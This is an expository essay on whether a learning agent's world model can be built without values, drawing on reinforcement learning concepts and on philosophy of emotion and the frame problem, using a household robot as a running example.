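# Can a Learned Agent's World Model Be Value-Neutral?

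## Learned agents, their world models and where reward comes in

A world model is the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what will happen, including after the agent's own actions. Some robots and game-playing programs have one, and on many accounts so do people and other animals. Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about whether an agent can build such a model before it cares about anything, or whether it needs some form of caring from the start.

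Suppose the owners of a household robot switch it on and give it no task. For a month it drives from room to room, opens doors and cupboards, and records what its camera shows. By the end it can predict that the door at the end of the hall leads to the kitchen, and that the tall white box in the kitchen is cold inside. Then someone tells it to fetch food, and it now has a goal. Did it need to care about something before then in order to learn the house?

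That depends on what "learn" and "care" mean for such a machine. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by trial and error, has exact terms for much of this.

### States, actions and reward

The agent is whatever makes the decisions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will. The philosopher Haas (2023) notes in *The Evaluative Mind* that this often includes parts of the agent's own body. At each time step the environment is in some state *s* (the robot is in the hall with nothing in its gripper). The agent takes an action *a* (drive through the far door), and the environment moves to a new state *s′*.

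The transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) are the chances of each next state, given the current state and the action. If the kitchen door sticks one time in ten, the robot's chance of reaching the kitchen from the hall is 0.9 and its chance of staying in the hall is 0.1. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

The robot's goal in the house comes from reward, not from anything described so far. Reward is a number that the learner receives at each step, and training pushes the learner to accumulate as much of it as possible over time. For the food errand, an engineer might set the reward at 10 when the robot gets hold of the food and at 0 on every other step. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the next step, 9 one step later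 and 8.1 two steps later.

At the start the robot knows neither the transition probabilities nor where the reward lies. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, copes with this by keeping an estimate Q(s,a) for every pair of state and action: the discounted reward to expect from taking that action there and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step it corrects one estimate. The rule, which the philosopher Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, uses as her basic example, comes to this:

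new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the actions *a′* available in the state it has just reached. The whole bracket is an error, the difference between what the robot found on this step and what it expected from its old estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the robot corrects at once.

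Suppose the estimate for "drive through the far door" is 2. The robot goes through, receives no reward, and enters the kitchen, where its best action has an estimate of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the bracket is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, half of 7 is 3.5, and the new estimate is 5.5. The estimate more than doubles because the door leads to a place from which reward is close. Over many trips, updates like this carry the effect of a reward at the end of a route back to its beginning.

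### Learning with and without a model

Q-learning is model-free. Its table records how good each action is but doesn't predict which room comes next. If every estimate starts at zero and every reward is zero during the month without a task, then every correction is also zero, and the table still contains only zeros after thirty days. Anything the robot learned about the house in that time must have come from another method.

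A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them, trying out sequences of actions in the model before it moves. It can therefore revise its estimates without acting. Haas gives the example of a newcomer to London who is travelling from Green Park to Russell Square while Holborn station is under renovation. The value of taking the blue line drops immediately, without the newcomer having to ride it. The robot's month gives it plenty of data for such a model, since it can count how often the kitchen door stuck whether or not anyone rewards it for getting through. When the order to fetch food arrives, an engineer attaches a reward to the food, and the planner works out a route from probabilities the robot already has. If the order changes to fetching laundry, the engineer moves the reward and the probabilities stay the same.

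So the mathematics at least can separate the facts, which are in P(s′|s,a), from the goal, which is in the reward. But the probabilities are defined over states, and this separation leaves open where the list of states came from.

### Given states and latent states

In simple problems the designer supplies the list of states. Aronowitz uses the example of tic-tac-toe, where the states can be the board positions, the actions are the player's available moves, and the reward is one point for a win and minus one for a loss. A robot in a house has no such list. It receives camera images, hardly any two of which are identical, and no single image contains everything relevant to what happens next. For example, once someone puts the milk in the fridge and shuts the door, the milk is out of sight, but a robot that has lost track of it will predict badly.

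Such a robot has to construct a latent state, an internal summary of its past observations and actions from which it can predict the future. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that infers this state from the interaction history. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that turning the summary back into images is optional. The summary leaves out some details, so it may or may not distinguish two brands of milk. Much of the dispute over neutrality is about what determines whether it does.

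Existing systems handle them differently. According to Wang and colleagues, the Dreamer agents learn compact latent dynamics and then train their policies on imagined sequences of events. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans with a learned model that never reconstructs the board or the screen. Zidan and colleagues write that this model predicts only the quantities that matter for planning.

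Definitions of a world model differ on whether it includes reward. Zidan and colleagues report a narrow definition from model-based reinforcement learning, which pairs learned transition probabilities with a reward predictor, and a broad one that covers any general-purpose simulator able to support what-if reasoning. Wang and colleagues define the term so that a reward or other task signal may, but need not, be among the model's inputs and outputs. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot research, finds the label applied to video generators, planning models with uninterpretable states, and learned practice environments. It argues for defining the term by what a model predicts, whatever its architecture or training. Under that definition, a model that learned from reward and one that never encountered reward can both qualify, so the question about the robot stays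 open.

### Learning by prediction alone

Counting is enough to model ten rooms and a sticking door. For camera images, engineers use neural networks and train them with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output was. Training adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

In self-supervised learning the right answer comes from the data, so no person has to label anything. The network predicts a hidden or future part of the data from the rest, and the loss compares the prediction with the actual data. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the robot's model assigned the kitchen a probability of 0.8 and the kitchen appeared, the loss is about 0.22. If the model had assigned it 0.1, the loss would have been about 2.3, and training would have changed the parameters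 much more.

This calculation doesn't include reward, so a wrong guess about the cellar raises the loss by the same amount whether the cellar holds food or old paint. Large systems now learn this way. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts the future in a space of learned features instead of pixels. According to the tutorial *Embodied Multimedia* (2026), this saves computation and makes the model less sensitive to visual distractions. Zidan and colleagues count V-JEPA 2 among the systems that show how large-scale self-supervised training can produce simulators fit for planning.

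Engineers can also combine the two by adding a second term to the loss that penalises wrong predictions of reward. This pushes the network to represent whatever reward depends on, because a mistake about the food now raises the loss more than a mistake about the wallpaper. Even with a pure prediction loss, the robot needs a policy to move it around the house. The robot might wander at random, follow a fixed route, or receive a bonus for visiting places that the model predicts badly. That bonus is formally a reward, even though it has nothing to do with food.

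### Reward, value function and values

Everyday language doesn't distinguish three things that the argument needs to keep separate. Haas uses a cup of coffee to illustrate two of them, an action's reward and the estimate of the total discounted reward expected from it. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but people do it every morning because it is a necessary step in making coffee. If drinking has a reward of 10, every other step has a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then the estimates are 8.1 for grinding, 9 for brewing and 10 for drinking.

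Those estimates make up the value function, which is the learned estimate of future reward from a state or an action. The table of Q-values is one example. It depends on reward, since all three numbers would be zero without the 10 at the end, but it depends just as much on facts about the world. If the grinder breaks, the estimate for grinding should fall sharply, even though the person likes coffee as much as before.

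An agent's values are what it cares about, however its internal workings implement that. Aronowitz sets out a theory that identifies values with reward, in order to argue that it is incomplete. One difficulty is that a reward is only a number with a time attached. Her character Masha cooks fish and noodles for her sister, and we could say that Masha values the cooking, the tasty food, her sister's happiness or her sister. A reward of 10 at seven in the evening fits all four descriptions. Something else in the agent or its surroundings has to connect the number to what it is about.

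In a robot, an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward, and can write it after the month in the house is over. Animals have no engineer, which leads Haas to what the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward: an animal receives only sensory observations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and must itself work out what they are worth. Evolved mechanisms may do this conversion for food and water. Another proposal is that, for people, reward reflects the distance to goals they have set themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school. Haas leaves open how the conversion works but assumes that it happens, partly because of findings from the 1990s that the firing of dopamine neurons closely tracks an error in predicted reward, much like the bracket in the Q-learning rule. If she is right, an animal never has a month without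 reward. The robot's situation may therefore have no natural counterpart, which is a reason to be careful when applying conclusions about one to the other.

### Emotion, evaluation and valence

Much of the older debate is about emotion, and it uses different terms than engineers do. Philosophers mostly use "emotion" for episodes that are about something, such as fear, grief or delight. Someone who fears a dog typically takes the dog to be dangerous, feels the fear, undergoes bodily changes such as a racing heart, and is ready to back away. Theories of emotion disagree about which of these components is essential. Valence is the positive or negative character of an emotion, thought or evaluation, such as the negative valence of fear or the positive valence of delight.

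Evaluation is broader than emotion because it covers any process that marks things as better or worse for the agent, whether or not the agent feels anything. It includes what Haas calls valuation, a mechanism that continually attaches reward and expected reward to sensations, objects, actions and moods, relative to the agent's goals and circumstances. Coffee, for example, gets a high value in the morning and a low one at bedtime, and the person need not notice this happening. A table of Q-values likewise ranks the robot's actions as better or worse, and few people would say the table has emotions. The claim that learning requires evaluation is therefore much weaker than the claim that learning requires emotion.

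### The two answers

Aronowitz observes that theories that separate an agent's picture of the world from its evaluation of the world are common in formal decision theory and among philosophers in the tradition of David Hume. An online exchange has also brought the dispute between these theories and their critics into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. "Value-neutral" has at least four meanings in these debates, so each answer below covers several related claims.

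According to the first answer, the robot can learn the house without caring about anything, because prediction alone is enough to build the model. The goal of fetching food comes afterwards, as a separate part that uses the model.

The second answer is that the robot could not have formed a usable picture of the house unless something in the robot already treated some things as more important than others. On this view, the order to fetch food gives a new direction to an agent that had been evaluating things all along.

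## Four meanings of value-neutral

An engineer who calls the household robot's model value-neutral could mean any of four things:

- Neutral training signal: engineers train the world model on prediction alone, with no reward term in its loss.
- Neutral data: what the learner observes does not depend on its values.
- Neutral categories: the distinctions that the model draws do not depend on the agent's values.
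- Replaceable goals: someone can exchange the agent's goals without retraining its world model.

### Lit rooms, dark rooms and food

The robot is in a large building where each room is either lit or dark and either has food or doesn't, so there are four states. At each step the robot can wait, which changes nothing, or move to a room it has not visited. Half of the rooms are lit, three in ten have food, and whether a room is lit is independent of whether it has food.

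Bisimulation is a standard test of whether the robot needs all four states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as equivalent when every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step that it starts in a room with food. Waiting in a room with food earns 1 whether the room is lit or dark, and moving on from either leads to more food with a probability of 0.3. The robot can therefore merge the two into one state, "food", and merge the two kinds of empty room into "no food". If the reward is for light instead, the same test merges the states into "lit" and "dark". *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) has a similar example, in which a learner groups its observations by where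 the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper.

Which states a robot can merge also depends on the building. Suppose a room holds food half the time when it follows a lit room, but only one time in ten when it follows a dark one. Light now predicts food, so the food-seeking robot needs all four states. The light-seeking robot still needs only two, because food does not predict light.

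*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of tests for grouping states. Bisimulation is the finest, so it merges the fewest states, and the coarsest test groups states by their best action. Under the coarsest test, the food-seeking robot's model again has only two states, even in the changed building, because the robot should wait wherever there is food and move on wherever there is none. The robot's designers have to decide how much the merged model should preserve.

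A pure predictor has no reward, and without reward, bisimulation merges everything into a single state because nothing distinguishes the rooms. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same failure in training. A network that learns only to predict its own next internal summary can map every situation to zero, which makes its predictions always right. A predictor therefore needs a target outside itself, usually sensor readings. If the robot must predict the readings of both a light meter and a scent detector, it has to keep all four states separate, because the readings after a step of waiting differ in each.

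The robot keeps four because its sensors register two things. Neither sensor registers temperature, so the robot can't distinguish a cold room from a warm one. If engineers replace the scent detector with a camera, the robot can't tell on entering a dark room whether it contains food. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) states the general condition that information cannot enter a model's internal state unless some training signal can identify it.

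A world model may leave out even information that the sensors supply. Vakalis built an artificial environment in which a hidden number, fixed for each episode, governed how each observation depended on the one before. The number could be inferred from the sequence of observations but not from any single one. None of the five models trained only to predict what came next held the number in any part of its state that Vakalis tested, and tracking it would have lowered their loss by only about 0.3 per cent. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the number, the model's state came to contain it, although one of the two training runs needed a tenfold increase in the weight on that output. The experiment was exploratory and used one synthetic environment, but it shows that training only for prediction can impose its own standard of relevance, based on how much a fact lowers the loss.

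### How the four senses come apart

A neutral training signal does not guarantee neutral data. Suppose two robots in the building where light predicts food train their world models on the same prediction loss, but one seeks food and the other seeks light. The light-seeker stops at the first lit room, so it only moves on from dark rooms, and it learns that one room in ten holds food. The food-seeker moves on from empty rooms, both lit and dark, and learns both probabilities, but it never learns what follows a room with food.

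Data can also affect categories. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a merging method that gives more weight to states the policy visits often. If the policy encounters only zero reward, this method can collapse the whole task into one state.

Neutral data do not guarantee neutral categories either. A robot on a fixed tour sees the same rooms whatever its goals, but a model trained to predict only the food reward can still merge lit and dark rooms into one category. Conversely, adding a reward term to the loss may leave the categories unchanged. In another of Vakalis's environments, where every observation showed all four quantities that mattered for the task, models trained to reconstruct their observations recovered all four with or without an added value target.

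How freely a robot's goal can be replaced is a matter of degree. If the model distinguishes only "food" from "no food", the owner can switch the robot from finding food to avoiding it without changing the model, but can't switch it to finding light. A model with all four categories can also fail if it predicts the next readings without taking the robot's own action into account. It has learned what happens when the robot seeks food, so its predictions go wrong when the robot starts to behave differently.

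| Robot | Neutral training signal | Neutral data | Neutral categories | Replaceable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts its sensors while seeking food | yes | no | yes | partly: it must first explore what it missed |
| Takes a fixed tour and predicts only the food reward | no | yes | no | only for goals about food |
| Takes a fixed tour and predicts its sensors and the reward | no | yes | yes | yes |
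| Predicts its sensors while seeking food, ignoring its own actions | yes | no | yes | no |

### Whose values

These definitions concern the agent's own values, but the values of two other groups can also affect a world model. The designers choose the sensors, the data and the loss. The values of the people the model describes shape what they do, and therefore what the data contain.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson rejects the idea that algorithms run free of all human values, partly because the data they learn from encode problematic social patterns. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg interprets calling an algorithm value-laden as a claim about the choices of the engineers who designed it. He sets aside the algorithm's own choices, "whatever that might mean".

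An agent's world model can also represent what people value accurately without the agent sharing those values. Suppose Anna, who lives in the robot's house, turns the lights off every evening because she likes the dark. Representing her preference helps the robot predict when the lights will be off, even if its own reward is for food alone.

### What a "must" claim has to show

Some critics of neutrality claim that values come first. This can mean that values come earlier in time or that an agent cannot have a world model without them. If an engineer gives the robot its food reward on the first day and the robot builds its model over the following month, the reward comes earlier, but the robot might have built the same model without it. In contrast, the robot cannot explore the house without a battery, no matter when someone installs it. Arguments that evaluation has priority over all other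 cognition need the second claim, that values are necessary for having a world model.

A similar distinction applies between what is usually true and what must be true. Johnson distinguishes whether engineers in fact let values in, for example under pressure to make a profit, from whether even a superhuman engineer without such interests could keep them out. Her claim is about the second question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Scientific Objectivity* draws the same distinction for science. It describes the value-neutrality thesis as the view that scientists can, at least in principle, gather evidence and accept theories without making moral, social or political judgments, so examples of biased scientists do not refute it.

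A claim that world models must be value-laden is therefore true only if they depend on values in every case within some stated class, so one counterexample in that class defeats it. The claim also has to specify whose values it means and which sense of neutrality fails. Johnson limits her claim to algorithms that work on real data and whose decisions affect people, so the imaginary building of lit and dark rooms would not be a counterexample.

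Johnson starts from the fact that finite data always fit more than one conclusion. An agent that has seen a thousand rooms where light made no difference to food could conclude that it never does, or that it will start to tomorrow. Every learner needs assumptions to choose between such conclusions. Johnson argues that engineers cannot justify their choice of assumptions without appealing to social and political considerations, and that even standards that seem free of these considerations, such as simplicity, may have them built in.

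Sterkenburg objects that an assumption may simply express what someone believes about the subject. An engineer who assumes that light switches do not move food is relying on a belief about buildings. Even if nothing ultimately justifies that belief, it doesn't follow that it must rest on a social value. But Sterkenburg agrees with much of Johnson's conclusion, because real designs also reflect convenience, the amount of computation required and the purpose of the system. He adds that designs are trivially "value-laden" if the term only means that values were among their causes, since someone had to decide that the project was worth doing.

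*Scientific Objectivity* discusses another argument that science must involve value judgments, which the philosopher Richard Rudner proposed in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so whoever accepts one has to judge how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. A world model can likewise give a 0.3 chance of food and leave the planner to decide whether the trip is worth the battery power. Heather Douglas objects that researchers already have to judge how bad errors would be at earlier stages, for instance when they classify an ambiguous tissue sample as benign or cancerous. An engineer who labels half-rotten fruit as food or waste for the robot faces the same problem.

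All of these arguments are about the people who build and use a model. Even if the arguments are correct, they leave open whether the robot itself had to care about anything.

### A thermostat, a weather model and a curious robot

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on below 20 and off above it. It predicts nothing, so it has no world model that could be neutral. It does sort temperatures into two categories that depend entirely on the setting. Yet its goal is fully replaceable, since anyone can turn the dial. Whether it evaluates anything depends on whether 18 degrees can be worse *for* a thermostat. If it can, then even a device this simple evaluates, and finding evaluation in every learner would tell us little.

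A thermostat that learns how fast the house cools, so it can start heating before morning, has a small world model. The cooling rate stays useful when the owner changes the setting to 17 degrees. But if the house is always kept at 20, the thermostat gets no data on how the house behaves at 10, so the data depend on the goal.

Weather models predict without acting or pursuing anything, so they pass all four tests trivially. Their designers' values are easier to see, in how the loss weights different variables. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny*, gives variables near the Earth's surface more weight "to prioritize variables with the highest societal impact". He also calls the weighting physics-based, because it uses air pressure as a stand-in for density, so the same weights have both a social and a physical justification. *Otter Weather* (2026) gives the temperature two metres above the ground a weight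 of 10 and every other surface variable a weight of 1. Neither loss contains a reward, so both training signals are neutral as defined here, although people decided which errors matter most.

They also decide what kind of accuracy to pursue. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that the German weather service has used in full operation since March 2026. Most such models train on longer forecasts, which improves their headline scores. The German team tried training on eight three-hour steps in a row but found this conflicted with keeping small-scale weather in the forecast, so it went back to single steps.

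The third case is a robot with no task whose only reward is its own prediction error. Its world model trains on prediction alone, which makes the training signal neutral. The reward determines where the robot goes and therefore what data it collects, so whether the data are neutral depends on whether curiosity is one of the robot's values.

### Are curiosity and accuracy values?

There is a good case that curiosity is a value. Suppose the robot has enough charge for one trip, either to the kitchen for food or to the unexplored cellar. If the bonus for exploring sends it to the cellar, the robot has ranked learning above food. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* similarly describes learning as having intrinsic value, alongside the extrinsic value of getting what one wants. The form of the bonus also affects which data the robot collects. A robot rewarded for prediction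 error could watch a randomly flickering lamp forever. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2025) gives its agent a different preference before any task, computed from the world model itself. Each action is then scored by how much it changes the prediction of the next state, so a lamp that flickers whatever the agent does adds nothing to the score.

On the other hand, curiosity favours no particular state of the building. The robot gets a bonus for a room while the room is unfamiliar and little or nothing afterwards, and what it learns there can serve many later goals. Someone who uses "values" to mean what an agent wants the world to be like can reasonably leave curiosity out.

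Philosophers similarly disagree about whether accuracy is a value. According to *Scientific Objectivity*, philosophers of science usually count predictive accuracy as a cognitive value, along with simplicity and scope, because they take such qualities to indicate truth. They contrast these with contextual values such as justice or pleasure, and the traditional ideal of value-free science excludes only the contextual ones. Sterkenburg reports that Eric Winsberg denies that the cognitive criteria are values in the relevant sense.

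Helen Longino doubts that the two kinds can be clearly separated. According to the encyclopedia, her doubts concern consistency, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness, but not accuracy. Lacey argues in *The Constitutive Values of Science* that a cognitive value must be defended in terms of the aim of science, and that adopting a particular aim is bound up with social values. The weather models fit his account, since their designers all want accuracy but still had to choose which errors to reduce.

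It also matters who values accuracy. Training makes a passive predictor more accurate, but this doesn't make the predictor care about accuracy. The question becomes harder when the agent can act to make its predictions come true. The free energy principle, a theory on which organisms perceive and act to minimise surprise, faces the objection that such an organism should stay in a dark room forever. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version from Peter Godfrey-Smith. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* replies that surprise is relative to a model with prior beliefs, some of them innate, such as an aversion to dehydration. Most agents would find being shut in a dark room very surprising, so they avoid it.

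This reply works only because the model already contains something most people would call a value. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes minimising free energy without preferences, which fits the agent's model to the world, from minimising it with preferences, which makes the fit practical and value-based.

If accuracy counts as a value, every trained world model is value-laden, including the weather models, because each has a loss. Since this is true of every trained model, it doesn't settle whether the robot had to care about food, light or anything else in the house. To establish that it did, critics of neutrality need to show that prediction and curiosity together are not enough to build a usable model.

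## The argument that emotions decide what is relevant

An argument from the philosophy of emotion suggests that a model built from prediction and curiosity alone would be hard to use. The household robot may know thousands of facts about the house, but only a few are relevant to fetching food, and it needs some way to pick them out. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions do this in people, as an answer to the frame problem, which is the problem of finding what is relevant to a decision without examining everything irrelevant.

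### Dennett's robots

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the problem with a story about three robots. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls and has started on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its task. Its bomb also goes off, while it is still outside the room adding to a list of thousands of implications to ignore.

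John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term "frame problem" in 1969 for a narrower problem. Early planning programs described a situation in formal logic and deduced what would be true after an action. To do this, they needed axioms stating what each action left unchanged, for example that a blue object is still blue after someone moves it. A general rule that blue things stay blue would be false, because someone might paint them. A program that tracks 50 features of a house and has 20 types of action could therefore need 1,000 axioms, nearly all of them stating that a type of action doesn't change a feature. Seager writes in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that logicians have since solved this problem by formalising the assumption that things stay as they are unless something acts on them.

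Even a robot with perfect knowledge faces the problem of relevance. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1's beliefs are already right, but it still has to find the one about the bomb among all the others in time. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is the problem of induction, which is about what to believe about the future given past evidence.

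Relevance also changes with the situation. Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, gives the example of a woman who has no milk in her fridge. Whether this matters depends on whether she is at the supermarket, has money with her or is about to go on holiday, and it stops mattering if an earthquake starts. Ransom borrows a distinction from Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) between choosing what to consider within a known context and recognising which context one is in.

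### De Sousa's proposal

De Sousa made his proposal in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). "No logic determines salience," he wrote. His argument comes to this:

1. An agent that has to decide in time can reason about only a small part of what it knows and could infer.
2. Reason cannot select that part by itself, because it would have to examine each item to find out whether the item was relevant.
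3. Emotions make some things salient, and so limit what the agent considers before it starts to reason.
4. Therefore evaluation comes before reasoning.

In *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, Majeed explains the third step through valence. Emotions feel good or bad, and they represent their objects as good or bad. People's attention is drawn to whatever is represented this way, and they neglect the rest.

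De Sousa thought that people learn these patterns from "paradigm scenarios", which pair a type of situation with a normal emotional response. Children meet the earliest ones in daily life, and stories and art add to them later. Seager gives the example of a pilot who sees a red warning light on the instrument panel. The light can terrify the pilot at once, though nobody is born afraid of red lights.

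Dylan Evans called this idea the search hypothesis of emotion in 2002. He describes deliberation as a search through a tree whose branches are possible actions, their consequences, the consequences of those, and so on. If the household robot has 20 possible actions at every step, there are about ten trillion ten-step plans. If something cuts the options to three at each step, 59,049 plans remain. Such a search needs a strategy for choosing which branch to follow next and a test for whether a result is acceptable, and Evans holds that emotions supply both.

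Ransom objects that Evans doesn't explain how emotions could choose the branch. An agent would seem to need to consider an option's consequences in order to feel that it is promising, and that already means following the branch. The proposal works if the agent has marked the option itself as good or bad after earlier experience. But the robot's Q-values are marks of this sort, so Evans's hypothesis may better support the claim that deliberation needs evaluation than the claim that it needs emotion.

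Seager develops de Sousa's idea using the psychologist J. J. Gibson's concept of affordances, which are what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. Firm ground, for example, affords walking. The physical facts behind an affordance can be extremely complicated, particularly in social life, but Seager says people experience them as simple properties such as attractive, dangerous or unfair, and can react at once. He admits that nobody can yet explain in detail how the brain picks out what is relevant.

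### Can reason do its own selecting?

De Sousa's argument assumes that an agent can consider only a small part of what it knows. Whether this is true depends on how much the agent knows. Dennett mentions Shakey, an early robot whose surroundings were so simple that it could consider every axiom. The robot in the building with four kinds of room could do the same. The argument therefore applies to people and to any robot that has learned an ordinary house in detail, but not to every agent with a world model.

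Majeed finds several arguments in de Sousa's discussion that reason can't select what is relevant. Checking every item would be too demanding and often take too long, and the number of possible inferences may be infinite. These are good objections to a reasoner that, like R2D1, checks one item at a time. A rule could limit which items the agent checks, but different situations call for different rules, so the agent would also need a way to choose the rule, then a way to choose that method, and so on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a similar regress of contexts, in which an agent can recognise its present context only through features that matter in some broader context. Ransom adds that even a finite regress can do harm if it takes longer than the time available.

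An automatic response ends the regress because it happens without a further decision about whether it should. According to Silenzi (2026), in *The frame problem in cognition, emotions, and decision-making*, Catherine Elgin argues that emotions end the regress this way. When fear makes the smoke in a restaurant salient, the diner doesn't ask which rule justifies attending to it. But a habit or a reflex ends the regress just as well. The regress therefore shows that some of the selecting has to happen without reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism that selects is evaluative.

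To support a conclusion about what every such agent must have, De Sousa therefore also has to show that only evaluation could select what is relevant.

### Filters without emotion

There are many candidates for what decides relevance. Silenzi reports the philosopher Wild's list, which includes tossing a coin, asking an expert, and rules of thumb such as "take the first" and "better safe than sorry". Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) reports that Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars favour the global workspace, a proposed system through which specialised processes in the brain share information.

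Learned association could also decide what is relevant. David Hume thought that the paths between ideas become easier to follow with use. On this view, a robot that has often found milk in the fridge would think of milk whenever it planned to open the door. But what usually goes together may not be what matters. Wagons often squeak and rarely carry bombs, so association alone might lead R1D1 back to thinking about the noise of the wheels.

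Some AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s gave their programs stereotypes of common situations, such as a restaurant visit, which fixed what to attend to and what to assume. Dennett grants that these programs often behaved sensibly, but they could not recover when events departed too far from the stereotype, and a designer had to repair them. He thought such a system would need a considerable ability to learn from its own errors. These failures show a limit of hand-written stereotypes, but they do not show that a filter which learns from prediction errors would fail the same way.

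Surprise needs no values either, only an expectation that turns out to be wrong. R1 is surprised too late, after it has already pulled the bomb out of the room. But a robot with a world model can compare outcomes before it acts. It predicts what will happen if it pulls the wagon and what will happen if it doesn't, and keeps only the differences. This discards the colour of the walls and the absence of elephants, and leaves the noise, the turning wheels and the new positions of the battery and the bomb. *Free Energy Projective Simulation* scores actions on a related principle.

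This filter removes most of the irrelevant facts using prediction alone, if the robot can compute the differences without listing everything that stays the same. It still doesn't rank the bomb above the noise, because the robot needs to know what it is trying to do before it can rank them. Silenzi adopts a definition on which information is relevant to a task if it makes achieving the task's goal more likely, so relevance in this sense depends on a goal. R1D1's goal is to rescue its battery. A planner could work backwards from that goal, find that an explosion would destroy the battery, and check where the bomb will be.

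Deciding what to do thus seems to require some standard of better and worse. But the designers could give the robot this standard just before the test, long after it had finished learning about wagons and bombs.

Ransom offers some evidence that people, too, can select what is relevant without emotion. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They had great difficulty with practical decisions in their own lives, but in the laboratory they found reasonable solutions to moral, social and practical problems and showed no deficit in theoretical reasoning. Damasio hypothesizes that these patients cannot revive the feelings that normally mark options as good or bad. If he is right, people can solve at least some problems without those feelings.

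### Does emotion depend on recognising the situation?

Even if emotions select what is relevant, they may rely on an earlier selection. A knife is a useful tool to someone making supper and a threat in other circumstances. A test feels different to a student who has studied and to one who hasn't. Ransom also borrows an example from Darwin, who noted that soup in a man's beard is disgusting although neither soup nor beards usually are. She argues that a person must recognise the context before they can have the appropriate emotion, so emotions can't explain how people recognise it. She allows that emotions help people choose what to consider once they know the context, alongside habit, background knowledge and other rules of thumb.

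Some emotions may need no context. A rabbit that sees a hawk swooping down runs away, whatever it was doing before. Ransom replies that few things are as consistently bad for people as a hawk is for a rabbit, and that the rabbit's running away is closer to a reflex than to reasoning.

Barth, in *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?* (2024), draws a more general conclusion. He accepts that emotions take part in cognition, but argues that they can't play a non-trivial role in solving the frame problem, because they depend on context and nothing that depends on context can play such a role. If he is right, many of the alternatives to emotion fail for the same reason, including habits and learned associations, which help in some contexts and mislead in others.

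Seager's comparison with vision suggests the best reply. In a well-known illusion, two squares on a chequered board are the same shade of grey, but one looks lighter because it lies in a shadow. The visual system takes the surroundings into account early, without the viewer first having to work out what kind of scene it is. Fear could likewise respond to the knife, the face of the person holding it and the empty street together. A rough first reaction could also direct attention to details that show what is going on, and those details could then correct the reaction. Dependence on context would then be no obstacle, because recognising the situation and responding to it would be parts of one process.

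This reply keeps a role for emotion but weakens de Sousa's conclusion. If recognition and emotion develop together, evaluation doesn't come before recognition. And in the pilot's case, a good deal of learning comes before the emotion, since the red light frightens only someone who has learned what it indicates.

### Do emotions have to ignore what the agent knows?

De Sousa believed that emotions help by temporarily imitating the information encapsulation of perception. A process is encapsulated if the agent's other knowledge and beliefs can't affect it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Jerry Fodor argued that encapsulated systems avoid the frame problem because they have so little information to search.

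Majeed argues that emotions don't need to be encapsulated to make things salient. Some fear arises without involving the cortex or the person's beliefs. Other fear arises after the person has consciously registered the threat, and background knowledge influences it. Both kinds direct attention. Encapsulation alone doesn't select what is relevant, because it shuts out background knowledge but lets in everything from the senses without marking any of it as important. It might even harm a robot facing a bomb, which would benefit from remembering where the exits are and that bombs are hard to defuse.

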